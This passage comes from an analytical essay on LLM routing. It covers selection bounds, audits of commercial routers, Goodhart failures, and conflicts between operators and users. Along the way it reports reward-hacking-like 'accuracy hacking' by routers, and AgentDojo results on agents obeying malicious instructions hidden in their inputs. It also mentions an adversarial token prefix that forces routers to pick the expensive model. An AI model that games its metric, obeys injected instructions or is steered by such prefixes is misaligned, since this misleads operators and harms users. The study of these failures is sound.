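How well these routers did depended on whether the requests were familiar. When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points depending on pool size. When Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole categories, it lost to that model by 3.6 to 8.2 points. A tuned version did slightly better on average than a model chosen using only the training data, but mostly because, for nearly all pools, it sent every unfamiliar request to a single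 model instead of routing.

A low harm rate on familiar requests is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of request, which a safety router is there to catch. The harm bound doesn't have this weakness, because it assumes nothing about the router's skill, but it still needs the models' own failure rates on the new requests. These rates are also uncertain. When Bhatti and Vaddina switched automated judges, a different model came out as the safest. The effect of unfamiliar categories also varied a lot and was large on only one of the seven safety test sets they examined.

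### Choices over many steps

An agent working on a long task may call a router dozens of times. Each choice among ten models allows up to 3.32 bits of selection relative to uniform routing. These bits add across calls, so 50 calls allow up to 166 bits, which is equivalent to picking one sequence of models out of 10⁵⁰.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the letters of a book as an example. It would take far more than a trillion random reorderings to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yet each letter is a choice among only 26, which is less than five bits. The improbability comes from an author choosing all the letters for the sake of the whole play.

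Most routers don't choose this way. Suppose that any single unsafe step spoils a task and that uniform routing carries a 0.1% risk per step, or about 5% over 50 steps. A router that raises the risk tenfold at every step brings the total to about 40%. This increase is serious but still less than tenfold, as long as one bad choice doesn't make later steps riskier.

Suppose the task goes wrong only if five particular steps each go to one particular model. Uniform routing would do this in one task out of 100,000, while a router that selects for the combination could do it every time. The K-fold bound applies separately to each of the five steps, so the bound for the whole task is a factor of 10⁵. This is arguably why Taylor found, as MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

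So the 166 bits matter mainly for a router that is rewarded for the whole sequence. A myopic router has no incentive to favour any particular combination of choices. Similarly, a million requests to a busy service allow 3.3 million bits in total, but nothing coordinates the choices across requests.

These ceilings don't apply to routers that write text, such as Router-R1 and xRouter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token the router writes allows up to 16.6 bits of selection, as much as five separate choices among ten models.

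### Room to improve and room to do harm

In practice, routers fall well short of their upper bounds, at least on accuracy. Bao and colleagues compared OrcaRouter with an oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks whichever of the ten models will do best on a request. The benchmark score combines accuracy and cost.

| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 70.31 |
| OrcaRouter, as submitted | 72.08 |
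| Same design, fitted to the benchmark's own results | 74.05 |
| Oracle router | 80.72 |

The submitted router captured 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Fitting the same design to the benchmark, which no operator could do in advance, raised this to only 36%. The gain in accuracy alone was larger, from 70.27% to 75.54%, but the router cost $1.00 per thousand requests, ten times as much as the best single model.

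Some of the remaining gap between routers and the oracle may be an artifact of how benchmarks score the oracle. Benchmarks often record one answer per model and count a question as solved if any of those answers is right. If two models each get a question right half the time, independently, this method gives the oracle a 75% chance of success, but a router that must choose one model can't do better than 50%. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, removed most of this error by drawing 30 answers per model to each of 500 maths problems. The best of the three models was right 96.1% of the time, and a router that knew every model's success rate on every problem would have reached about 97.4%. An oracle built from single answers could have scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark kept.

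A router that sees only the request may be unable to close even a real gap in accuracy between the best single model and the oracle. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves that the best achievable accuracy lies between the two, depending on what the router can observe. If nothing it observes changes which model is most likely to succeed, routing gains nothing. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many of them levelled off at a similar accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data and larger encoders helped only modestly. The routers had learned which models were generally strong but were poor at predicting which would succeed on a particular hard request.

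This evidence suggests that routers barely optimize accuracy, but it doesn't show that they can do little harm. Headroom measures how much a router could improve on the best model, while harm depends on how far below that model it could fall. In Chen's pool, perfect routing would add about 1.3 points to the best model's accuracy. A router that always chose the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, would be right only 76.2% of the time, 20 points below the best model.

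Accuracy scores also leave out safety. Suppose two models are equally accurate, so the headroom is zero, but the cheaper one gives unsafe answers 40% of the time and the other 1%. The standard rule breaks the tie on price and sends every request to the cheaper model. This loses no accuracy but produces the highest unsafe rate that any router could with that pool.

Headroom on a safety benchmark also fails to show how much harm a router could add. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that a perfect router that commits to a model before the agent starts could reduce harm there by at most two points, because one model was already almost perfect. But in one family of attacks, GPT-4o had a harm rate of 48% without added defences and 7% with the strongest defence. A router that sent agents to the undefended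 version could increase harm by far more than two points. Because harm depends on the defences as well as the model, an operator calculating the harm bound should enter a separate rate for each combination in the pool.

### Selection during training

The log K bound applies only to selection at run time, when the router picks a model for a request. Training selects the router itself from an enormous number of possible routers. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 5,000 training requests to ten models, so singling out one assignment would take about 16,600 bits. OrcaRouter has only 4,240 weights (424 inputs times ten models), so it can't represent most of these assignments, but training can still exert far more selection than the 3.32 bits that log K allows at run time for ten models.

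That selection can act only through the router's choice of a model name, so the harm bound still holds for every request. But training can control very precisely which requests get which name. A new version of a router might make the same choices as the old one except on one request in a thousand, which it sends to the 40% model instead of the 1% model. Those two models' shares of traffic would each change by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a dashboard. The risk of an unsafe answer on the rerouted requests would be 40 times higher, and these may be the requests where an unsafe answer matters most. An assessor would find the change only by testing that kind of request separately.

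People add more selection when they choose among finished models or routers by their test scores. Picking one of 44 models adds at most 5.5 bits, but even that can make a measured harm rate badly misleading. In each of Bhatti and Vaddina's held-out test sets, at least one of the 44 models had a harm rate of zero, while the model that had looked safest on the training requests gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the test requests on average. Someone who picked the best-scoring model on the test data would have reported zero, with no good reason to expect zero from the next unfamiliar category. The gap was only about 3 points when training and test requests came from the same categories. The 11.3% counts an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it, and with one judge's labels alone the gap shrank to 1.2 points.

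## Comparing what the router is trained for with what is wanted

A bound on selection limits how far a router can shift outcomes, whichever direction training pushes it. To find the direction, an assessor can write down the exact quantity that training rewards and work out what a router that maximized it perfectly would do. If that behaviour is unwelcome, the target has a Goodhart gap, and a more accurate router will widen it. The assessor then checks whether the real router behaves that way. Its failures may instead come from missing the target or from a poor pool of models chosen by the operator. The cause matters because a bad target needs replacing, a missed target calls for better data, and a poor pool calls for different models.

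### An audit of six commercial routers

The main evidence is *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026), which audited six commercial routers in 14 settings. The 800 test queries came from 17 benchmarks, with 100 in each of eight categories, from coding and office work to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each router received only the text of the query. The researchers recorded which model it picked, ran that model themselves and graded the answer, so prices and grading were the same for every router. They also ran 26 models on every query and measured the query's difficulty as the share that failed.

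The baseline chose at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash (cheap) and Claude Opus 5 (expensive), with the odds set so that its average cost matched the router's. Azure's Balanced setting, for example, answered 72.8% of queries correctly at $15.69 per thousand. The baseline answered 81.2% correctly at the same cost.

| Router (settings) | What it goes by | Accuracy against the coin toss, in points | Models it used |
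|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (6) | Which models users chose most for such tasks in the past week | −2.0 to −8.8 | 6 to 10, from up to 415 |
| Microsoft Azure (2) | Predicted quality, within a mode | −2.2 and −8.4 | 10 and 13, from 21 |
| Not Diamond (2) | Estimated quality and cost | −4.1 and −8.8 | 5, from 132 |
| vLLM Semantic Router (1) | Past accuracy in each category, with no cost term | −1.0 | 6, from 26 |
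| Nadir (2) | Estimated quality and cost, in tiers | −1.4 and −1.8 | 2 and 3, all Claude models |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive (1) | Quality, cost, delay and reliability in live traffic | −10.5 | 96, from 187 |

No router beat the coin toss, and only vLLM's came within the margin of error of it. The auditors had fitted vLLM's router to their own training data.

The baseline is hard to beat, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 at 4% of the price. The auditors knew this when they chose the pair, and some of the routers didn't offer Flash yet. For those routers, the auditors repeated the comparison with an older pair, GPT 5.6 Luna and Sol. Five of the 14 settings then came within the margin of error, and the rest still lost. The need to explore many models may partly explain OrcaRouter's result. It had 1,000 warm-up queries, fewer than six for each of its 187 models,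 whereas the version that came second on RouterArena had only ten models.

A router that perfectly maximized accuracy minus λ times cost would always score at least as well on that measure as a random choice between two models in its pool, because it could choose randomly in the same way. The routers that scored worse than a random choice between two models available to them were therefore not maximizing that quantity well, whatever flaws it has as an objective.

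Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of what they saw to the router's training target. They describe four patterns: difficulty blindness (harder queries don't go to stronger models), length reversal (queries with long answers go to cheaper models), semantic matching (the router chooses models by topic) and roster suboptimality (the pool contains the wrong models). In their view, the usual way of scoring routers rewards the first three.

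### Why the hardest queries stay with the weak model

The argument about difficulty uses the Rasch model from educational testing, which fitted the audit's results well. It gives each model an ability θ and each query a difficulty d, and puts the chance of a correct answer at σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the strong model has ability θ1 and the weak one θ2, then escalating a query, meaning sending it to the strong model, raises the chance of success by

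gain(d) = σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d)

This gain is largest at d = (θ1 + θ2)/2, midway between the two abilities, and shrinks towards zero on either side. With θ1 = 2 and θ2 = 0:

| Difficulty d | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both models usually succeed on the easy query and fail on the hard one, so paying more for the strong model gains little in either case. The standard rule escalates a query when the gain exceeds a cutoff of λ times the price difference, and this cutoff was 0.19 in the earlier worked example. At that cutoff, the rule would escalate queries with difficulties from about −1.2 to 3.2 and leave all harder ones to the weak model.

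Wang and colleagues checked this with gpt-oss-20b as the weak model and Opus 5 as the strong one, escalating one fifth of the queries at a time. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when they escalated the hardest fifth. The direction of the result was the same on every other dataset they tried except RouterBench, an older benchmark.

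Predicting whether the weak model will fail is a worse training target for a router. At d = 4 the weak model fails 98% of the time, but escalation corrects the answer to only one query in ten. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) reports this problem in routers that decide how much models should collaborate on a task. Two of the trained routers solved about 61% of tasks, while a rule that made one fixed choice for each tier of task solved 65%. Some language models acting as routers solved more, but they escalated too far in 63 to 71% of cases.

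It's harder to say whether the commercial routers had learned the curve. The auditors measured difficulty blindness with a statistic, γ, which is +1 if the harder of two queries always goes to the more capable model, −1 if it always goes to the less capable one, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. No setting scored above +0.20. But a router that escalated only the queries between the 40th and 60th percentiles of difficulty, a band the auditors found to be efficient, would score zero, because as many queries lie above the band as below it. So a low γ could come from either a router that has learned the curve perfectly or one that picks at random. To tell them apart, an assessor would need to plot the escalation rate against difficulty and look for a hump.

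### Why short answers get the strong model

Most routing benchmarks count the actual cost of each answer, and long answers cost more. Suppose that escalating a query with a short answer costs an extra 0.5 cents and raises the chance of success by 0.10, while escalating one with a long answer costs an extra 10 cents and raises it by 0.46. Ten cents then buys either 20 short escalations, which add two correct answers on average, or one long escalation, which adds about half a correct answer. A perfect optimizer would therefore spend its budget on queries with short answers first.

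Wang and colleagues call this accuracy hacking. When they escalated the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers, accuracy was 59.5% at $1.03 per thousand queries. Escalating the hardest fifth gave 1.6 points more and cost about $69. Random routing between the same two models cost $20 for 59.3% accuracy. Under this scoring, a router given every query's true difficulty, which escalated the hardest first, scored 6.4 points below random routing at $40, because the hardest queries also tend to have the longest answers.

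The router does save money, since operators pay by the token, but its training target values answers in a questionable way, counting a one-word trivia answer and a working program as one correct answer each. Whether escalating short-answer questions is reward hacking depends on what users want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the strict definition, under which optimizing the proxy must lower performance on the true objective. Escalating short-answer questions raises accuracy compared with escalating nothing, so it would count as reward hacking only if users ended up worse off, for instance because their long and difficult tasks had previously gone to the strong model.

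The evidence that commercial routers do this is mixed. Queries with longer answers tended to be harder (γ = 0.52), so a router that responded to difficulty would send them to more expensive models. Nadir's two settings strongly favoured expensive models for long answers, but five other settings favoured cheaper ones. Three of those five belong to OpenRouter, which routes by popularity, so a learned trade-off between accuracy and cost can't directly explain their behaviour. Wang and colleagues claim only that the makers probably judge their routers by this standard, whether or not the routers optimize it.

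### Going by topic, and choosing the pool

Most of the routers sent nearly all the queries from a given benchmark to the same model, largely regardless of difficulty. The same behaviour sent harmful prompts to the weaker model in the tests by Kassem and colleagues. Routing this way can look efficient. In the audit, simply assigning each benchmark to one model beat random routing at the two lowest budgets when the auditors charged each answer at its actual cost. It only tied or lost when they charged every answer at its model's average cost, so much of its advantage had come from short answers. Routing by benchmark is also fragile, because if the maths questions in the training data are hard, the router learns to send all maths to the strong model, including simple sums.

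Routers may rely on a query's topic because its difficulty is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues built a difficulty predictor from the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model. Its predictions correlated with true difficulty at γ = 0.59 on familiar categories of query but at only 0.12 on unfamiliar ones.

They then built their own router, which used this predictor to choose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. It avoided all four patterns and was about as accurate as the coin toss. They also found that, even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, a pool of two models came within one point of the best pool of any size. They conclude that when a commercial router loses to random routing, its pool is the more likely cause. That seems right for most of the deficit, since removing the other patterns gained so little.

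Azure's results suggest that poor predictions contributed too. In the audit, Balanced mode was 6.5 points less accurate than Quality mode. If Balanced mode's quality band of 1 or 2% still applied in August 2026, the quality predictions must have been quite inaccurate on these queries.

### A router that ignores the request

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, studied a simpler failure. They ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model on 51,689 queries and labelled each query with the smallest size that got full marks. One of the four models graded all the answers, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They then trained three routers to predict this label, using 12,000 everyday instructions. The correct label was the smallest model for 79.3% of these instructions.

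All three routers learned to pick the smallest model almost every time. Their accuracy on new instructions was between 79.27% and 79.40%, which is what always picking that model would score. Garg and Sagtani then replaced the request features with random numbers in one run and shuffled the labels among the requests in another. Both runs scored 79.30%, so the routers had learned the proportions of the labels and practically nothing about the requests.

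This happens because training rewarded the router for matching as many labels as possible, and if no request looks more likely than not to need a larger model, the best guess is always the smallest. The training target also treats sending an easy request to a large model as just as bad as sending a hard request to a small one. One router sent 621 hard requests to a small model and one easy request to a large model. It scored 39.2% on medical exam questions, while the largest model scored 83.3%. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should get, the small model answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

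Garg and Sagtani argue that the task is learnable, because a version that gave each label equal weight sometimes picked the larger models. This is thin support, since that version found the right label 31% of the time, averaged over the four labels, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some of the imbalance comes from how designers build labels. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example in which the small model succeeds on 60% of requests and ties go to the cheaper model. "Small" is then the majority label, although only the mid-sized model meets the quality target. Grading errors can add to the imbalance. On MMLU, the grader gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% had the right letter, and length limits cut off 65% of all MMLU answers. These errors didn't cause the collapse that Garg and Sagtani observed, because they trained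 on other data, but the errors would mislead a router trained on MMLU.

### Routing collapse

Moslem and Kelleher describe "routing collapse", in which routers that predict a score for each model pick the most expensive model more and more often as the budget grows, even when cheaper ones would do. They attribute this to near-ties between the predicted scores, where a small error can change the choice.

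Lai, Chen and Ye, who reported the effect, have since revised that explanation in *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026). Random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one, and when the team added symmetric noise to the scores, the expensive model did win about half of the ties. When they also gave each model a small bonus in line with its general ability, the expensive model won 68 to 79% of ties, depending on the benchmark. Trained routers contain such a bonus because they learn that some models are better on average. One trained router picked the expensive model in 97.6% of ties. When the team removed each model's average score from this and two other types of router, the rate fell to between 46 and 49%.

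Ties are common enough for this to be costly. On 94.7% of RouterBench's test queries, models at different prices did equally well. Several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it, whereas an oracle router that broke ties by choosing the cheapest model would have sent it less than 20% of them.

A router that perfectly optimized the target could use either of two equally good models, because the target includes cost only as a spending limit. The operator prefers the cheaper one, but the target doesn't reflect that preference. Lai and colleagues trained a router to prefer the cheaper model in a tie, and it matched the strongest model's accuracy on RouterBench at 89% of the cost. But removing only the tie-breaking rule raised that cost by 0.2 points, and by at most 1.5 on three other benchmarks, so most of the improvement came from other changes to the training.

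### Which failures come from the target

| Failure | What a perfect optimizer would do | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest queries stay with the weak model | The same | Proxy followed too well, if routers have learned the curve at all |
| Short answers get the strong model | The same | Proxy followed too well in the auditors' tests, unclear in commercial routers |
| One model per topic | Also use differences within a topic | Proxy followed badly |
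| Accuracy below a coin toss | Never lose to models in its own pool | Poor choice of models, then poor predictions |
| Always the smallest model | The same, if the features reveal little | Proxy followed too well |
| Always the most expensive model | Choose either model in a tie | A missing cost preference, plus a learned bias |

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that many writers use to sort Goodhart failures by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so choosing the highest score partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a router that takes the highest of ten estimates will tend to pick a model it has overrated. In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range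 where the proxy and goal were related, which a router has little room to do when it chooses from a short list of models.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers are both longer and better, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Routing by topic is similar. Maths questions in a benchmark may be hard because examiners wanted hard questions, but being about maths doesn't make a question hard. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone to game the proxy. Moslem and Kelleher report that Shafran and colleagues did this to routers in 2025 with a short string of tokens that, when added to the start of any request, made the router send it to the expensive model.

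*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this taxonomy helps people design tests but doesn't establish that an observed failure has a particular mechanism. Accuracy hacking is hard to place in the taxonomy because it follows directly from how the target prices and counts answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies by outcome instead. As the proxy score rises, the goal may keep rising with it, stop being related to it (weak Goodhart) or fall to its lowest value (strong Goodhart). An assessor can look for this without knowing the mechanism, by comparing versions of a router that score progressively higher on the target and checking whether users' results still improve.

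### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic would say that most of this is ordinary engineering. Unbalanced labels are a common problem with a standard remedy, Lai and colleagues' tie-breaking rule is one line in a training objective, and an operator can shorten a list of 187 models in an afternoon. Nothing in the audit suggests a hidden aim, and a router that does worse than a coin toss seems unlikely to be optimizing too strongly.

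This is largely correct about the commercial routers. Their biggest losses came from bad pools and bad predictions, and better engineering would reduce both. But it would make accuracy hacking worse, because a router that predicted answer lengths more accurately would be better at finding queries that are cheap to escalate. An assessor can therefore improve the predictor, keep the target the same, and see which failures shrink and which grow. The failures that grow come from the target, and they would look like progress in a test of average accuracy.

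### A correction that rests on a value judgement

Wang and colleagues propose a revised way to score routers. It assigns every answer its model's average cost and tests whether the router can tell hard queries from easy ones within a single benchmark. It also rewards a router for sending hard queries to the strong model, whether or not that model answers correctly. Hard queries are those that at least half of the 26 models failed.

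They acknowledge that this last change rests on a judgement. If no model can answer a query, accuracy is the same whichever one tries. They believe that users would still want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew that a weaker one had answered. They make the change optional for readers who disagree. Some designers disagree. According to Moslem and Kelleher, Firewall Routing is designed to keep unsolvable queries away from the large model, and AutoMix returns the small model's answer when it classifies a query as unsolvable. On that view, what the audit calls difficulty blindness is partly a sensible way to limit spending.

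A perfect optimizer of the revised score would send every hard query to the most expensive model, at any price, even where the answers were no better. In the auditors' pool, Opus 5 cost about 25 times as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its lead on the hard queries was 7.2 points with a margin of error of 7.6. An operator might reasonably refuse to pay that much more for such an uncertain gain. Charging average costs removes the reward for picking short answers, but the score then no longer matches what the operator is billed.

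### Whether there is a true goal to miss

This disagreement raises a philosophical objection to calling a target a proxy, which assumes that the target stands for something definite. If reasonable people differ over who should answer an impossible question, perhaps there is no true goal, and so no gap to measure. Critics can also use the word to explain any bad result, by claiming afterward that avoiding it was part of what everyone really wanted.

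Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* partly answers the first complaint. It identifies conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm, and those conditions assume little about the "true" goal. People only need to be able to rank the relevant outcomes from better to worse, without assigning them numbers, and the ranking may have gaps. For a router, an assessor can say that an undetected bug is worse than a slow answer without deciding how the router should handle an impossible question.

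In Neth's model, limited resources produce several good things, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. In one example, value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Maximizing x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. A flawed proxy can still improve on a poor starting point. Total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they both start at 2.

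Neth therefore separates two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best that was achievable, and actual proxy loss compares it with the situation before. The audit measured something close to ideal proxy loss. OrcaRouter's 71.0% was 10.5 points below what two well-chosen models would have achieved at that price, but an operator whose only model scored 65% would still have gained by adopting it. The critic tends to have ideal proxy loss in mind, while the sceptic tends to think of actual proxy loss.

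His result concerns the long run, and it assumes that an optimizer can keep giving up what the proxy ignores to gain more of what the proxy measures. A router can't do this indefinitely, because the worst model in its pool limits how much it can give up. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which way a router's target pushes it than to how far it will go.

Answering the complaint that "proxy" explains too much takes discipline more than theory. Assessors who decide what users should get only after seeing the router's results will always find a gap between that and what the router is trained for. If they write it down beforehand, the results can show that they were wrong about the gap.

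## Telling a misaligned router from an operator's cost-cutting

A user who gets a poor answer from a small model can't tell whether the router sent the request there by mistake or the operator decided that a better answer wasn't worth the money. The remedies differ because an operator will probably want to fix routing mistakes, which hurt the operator too, but won't see deliberate cost-cutting as a problem.

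### Splitting the user's loss

An assessor can separate these causes by comparing three ways of routing the same requests to the same pool: the policy that would serve users best, the policy that would serve the operator best, and the policy the router actually follows. If U is the average value that users get under a policy, then

U(users' best) − U(router) = [U(users' best) − U(operator's ideal)] + [U(operator's ideal) − U(router)]

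The left side is the users' total loss. On the right, the bracket comparing the two ideals measures the conflict of interest, which is what users lose because the operator wants something else, such as lower costs. The bracket containing the router measures how far the router departs from what the operator wants.

Suppose the users' best policy would solve 90% of requests, the operator's ideal policy 86%, and the actual router 81%. Users lose 9 points, 4 from the conflict of interest and 5 from the router's departure from the operator's policy. Such a departure can also help users. A router that sends too many requests to the large model might solve 88%, and then users lose only 2 points while the operator overspends. This may happen often. *The Routing Plateau* found that routers picked the model that was strongest overall far more often than the others, although the models that could answer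 correctly were spread more evenly across the pool. Where the strongest model is also the most expensive, users may benefit from the error.

The split is algebraic, so it holds for any numbers, but it becomes informative only once the assessor can say what the operator's ideal policy is. The operator's written objective is the natural way to define that policy, but it may express the operator's wishes badly. The router's departure from those wishes then comes partly from the badly written objective and partly from the router's failure to meet it.

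Wang and colleagues blamed the pool of models for most of the commercial routers' losses to random routing. An operator who chooses a bad pool is responsible for the result, but isn't cutting costs if the router gives worse answers than random routing at the same price.

### Data and tests

To measure the conflict of interest, an assessor needs each model's results on the same requests, what each answer cost the operator, some measure of its value to users, and the operator's objective, including λ. To measure the router's departure, the assessor also needs a log of its choices. The log doesn't contain answers from the models the router didn't choose. To get them, the operator can run those models on a random sample of live requests, then have someone grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

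The assessor can then score the router on the operator's declared objective. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) scores routers this way, using recorded rewards and costs for every model, with whole families of tasks held out and results averaged over 13 cost weights. A router that copied the choices that had worked on similar past requests scored 0.6615 on RouterBench, while always using the best single model scored 0.6618. Requests that looked similar often came from a family of tasks that was a poor guide to which model to use. Changing how the router represented requests, while keeping the models, cost weights and routing rule the same, raised its score to 0.7007. The earlier shortfall of 0.039 therefore came from the router and not from the operator's objective.

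Setting the cost weight λ to zero tests whether that weight made users' results worse. The router's predictions stay the same, so if the results recover fully, the weight was responsible. Any remaining loss has another source, perhaps poor predictions or a quality score that omits what users care about. The test can miss a preference for cheap models that entered through the training labels, for example because ties counted as wins for the cheaper model.

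Customers can sometimes run a rough version of this test by changing a setting. For example, the auditors found a gap between Azure's Quality and Balanced modes that was far wider than the quality band Microsoft had described, so the stated aim of saving money probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The way an operator picks a router can also go wrong. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026), the router that won an audit was deployed in 92% of cases, and in 30% of cases it was deployed and then failed. The failures were small, with an average severity of about one percentage point. Users of such a router get worse results than the audit indicated, although nobody intended this.

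### A perfect router that fails its users

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyses a case in which the router makes no mistakes. An operator can use a standard model or a reasoning model for a user's task. Each attempt costs the operator c, makes the user wait for time t, and succeeds with probability p. All three are higher for the reasoning model. Completing the task is worth V to the user. After a failed attempt, the user either tries again or gives up. If the user gives up, the operator incurs a penalty P, which represents the risk of a cancelled subscription.

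The operator moves first, choosing which model gets the first attempt and how often to escalate to the reasoning model after the standard model fails. The user sees this policy and decides whether to keep trying.

That decision depends on the net value of one attempt, V × p − t. If it is positive for both models, the user keeps trying until the task succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts on average. The operator's average cost per success is then c/p, and the user's average net value is V − t/p. The table uses V = 1.

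| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Operator's cost per attempt (c) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| User's waiting cost per attempt (t) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average number of attempts (1/p) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Operator's cost per success (c/p) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| User's utility (V − t/p) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The operator prefers the standard model and the user prefers the reasoning model. Mahmood calls the user's loss, here 0.033, the misalignment gap. A router that sends every task to the standard model carries out the operator's ideal policy, so its departure from that policy is zero and the user's whole loss comes from the conflict of interest with the operator. Mahmood proves that when both models are worth retrying, the gap disappears only if the model that is cheaper per success also makes the user wait less per success.

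The user loses 0.033, about a quarter of the 0.133 the operator saves. Mahmood measures both in money, so the operator could refund the user 0.05 per task and both would be better off than if the reasoning model had done the task. Using the cheaper model is therefore not wasteful in itself. The conflict is over who keeps the saving, and under a fixed-price subscription the operator does.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a user's loss comes from the router or from the operator's cost-cutting. Suppose the reasoning model in the example cost the operator 0.15 per attempt instead of 0.30. Its cost per success would drop to 0.17, below the standard model's 0.20, so the operator would now prefer it, as the user does. But a router trained to minimize the cost of a single attempt would still send every task to the standard model. The user would see the same choices and lose the same 0.033 as before.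 The whole loss would now come from the router departing from what the operator wants, and the operator would lose money too.

#### Keeping the user, or letting the user go

Users with less valuable tasks have less patience. If the task is worth only 0.18 at the original costs, an attempt has a net value of −0.01 on the standard model and 0.012 on the reasoning model. By Mahmood's formulas, the user will then stay after a failure only if the chance of escalation is at least 43%.

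If losing the user would cost the operator more than 0.28, the operator's best policy is to start with the standard model and escalate 43% of failures, the smallest share that keeps the user from leaving. The user is no better off than if they had given up at the first failure, and the operator gets all the benefit of escalating. If losing the user would cost less than 0.28, the operator never escalates and lets the user leave.

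Slowing the models down can also save the operator money. Mahmood proves that this lowers the operator's costs, or leaves them unchanged, whenever P is no higher than the lower of the two costs per success, which is 0.20 in the table. With V = 1 again and P = 0.10, suppose the operator raises the waiting cost of the standard model from 0.10 to just over 0.50. Retrying is then no longer worthwhile, so the user leaves after one failure. The operator's expected cost is 0.10 for the attempt plus half of the 0.10 penalty, or 0.15 instead of 0.20. The user's utility falls from 0.80 to slightly below zero. Someone who examined only the router would find nothing wrong, because it still picks the same model.

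Mahmood suggests three protections against this: users who readily cancel, a guarantee from the operator, and a way for users to choose the model themselves. Each either makes losing a user more expensive or takes the decision away from the operator.

These are theorems about a simplified market, with no measurements from a real service. Mahmood acknowledges that users rarely know the routing policy and that the chance of success may change from one attempt to the next. A model that has failed a task once is probably more likely to fail it again, which would raise the standard model's cost per success and bring the operator's interests closer to the user's.

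### ChatGPT's router

GPT-5's router is the best known and the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, how often people preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not name cost among these signals, but its list may be incomplete. Smaller versions of the models took over once users reached their usage limits, so OpenAI could also limit costs without relying on the router's choices.

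OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how the company gradually handed the choice back to users.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with automatic switching, becomes the default for logged-in users |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking, and GPT-4o returns for paid users |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for the Free and Go plans |
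| 17 March 2026 | On paid plans, automatic switching moves to a settings menu |
| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro users get a slider for how much thought goes into an answer |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro |

#### The launch and the cost-cutting theory

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after the launch users complained about lost models, worse performance and a lack of control. Some suspected that OpenAI was deceiving them. One cause was that the router broke down. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also announced changes to the router's decision boundary and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

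Many observers suspected cost-cutting. Futurism's *Being Stingy Stings* relayed an argument from The Register, a technology news site, that keeping many models online is expensive and that removing them suggested an effort to save money. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* proposed a different commercial motive, which was that a router that recognizes what a user wants could also recognize which requests might earn money. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* guessed that OpenAI had hoped to save money but argued that routing may have increased its computing costs, because the system had to process a new set of instructions each time it changed models.

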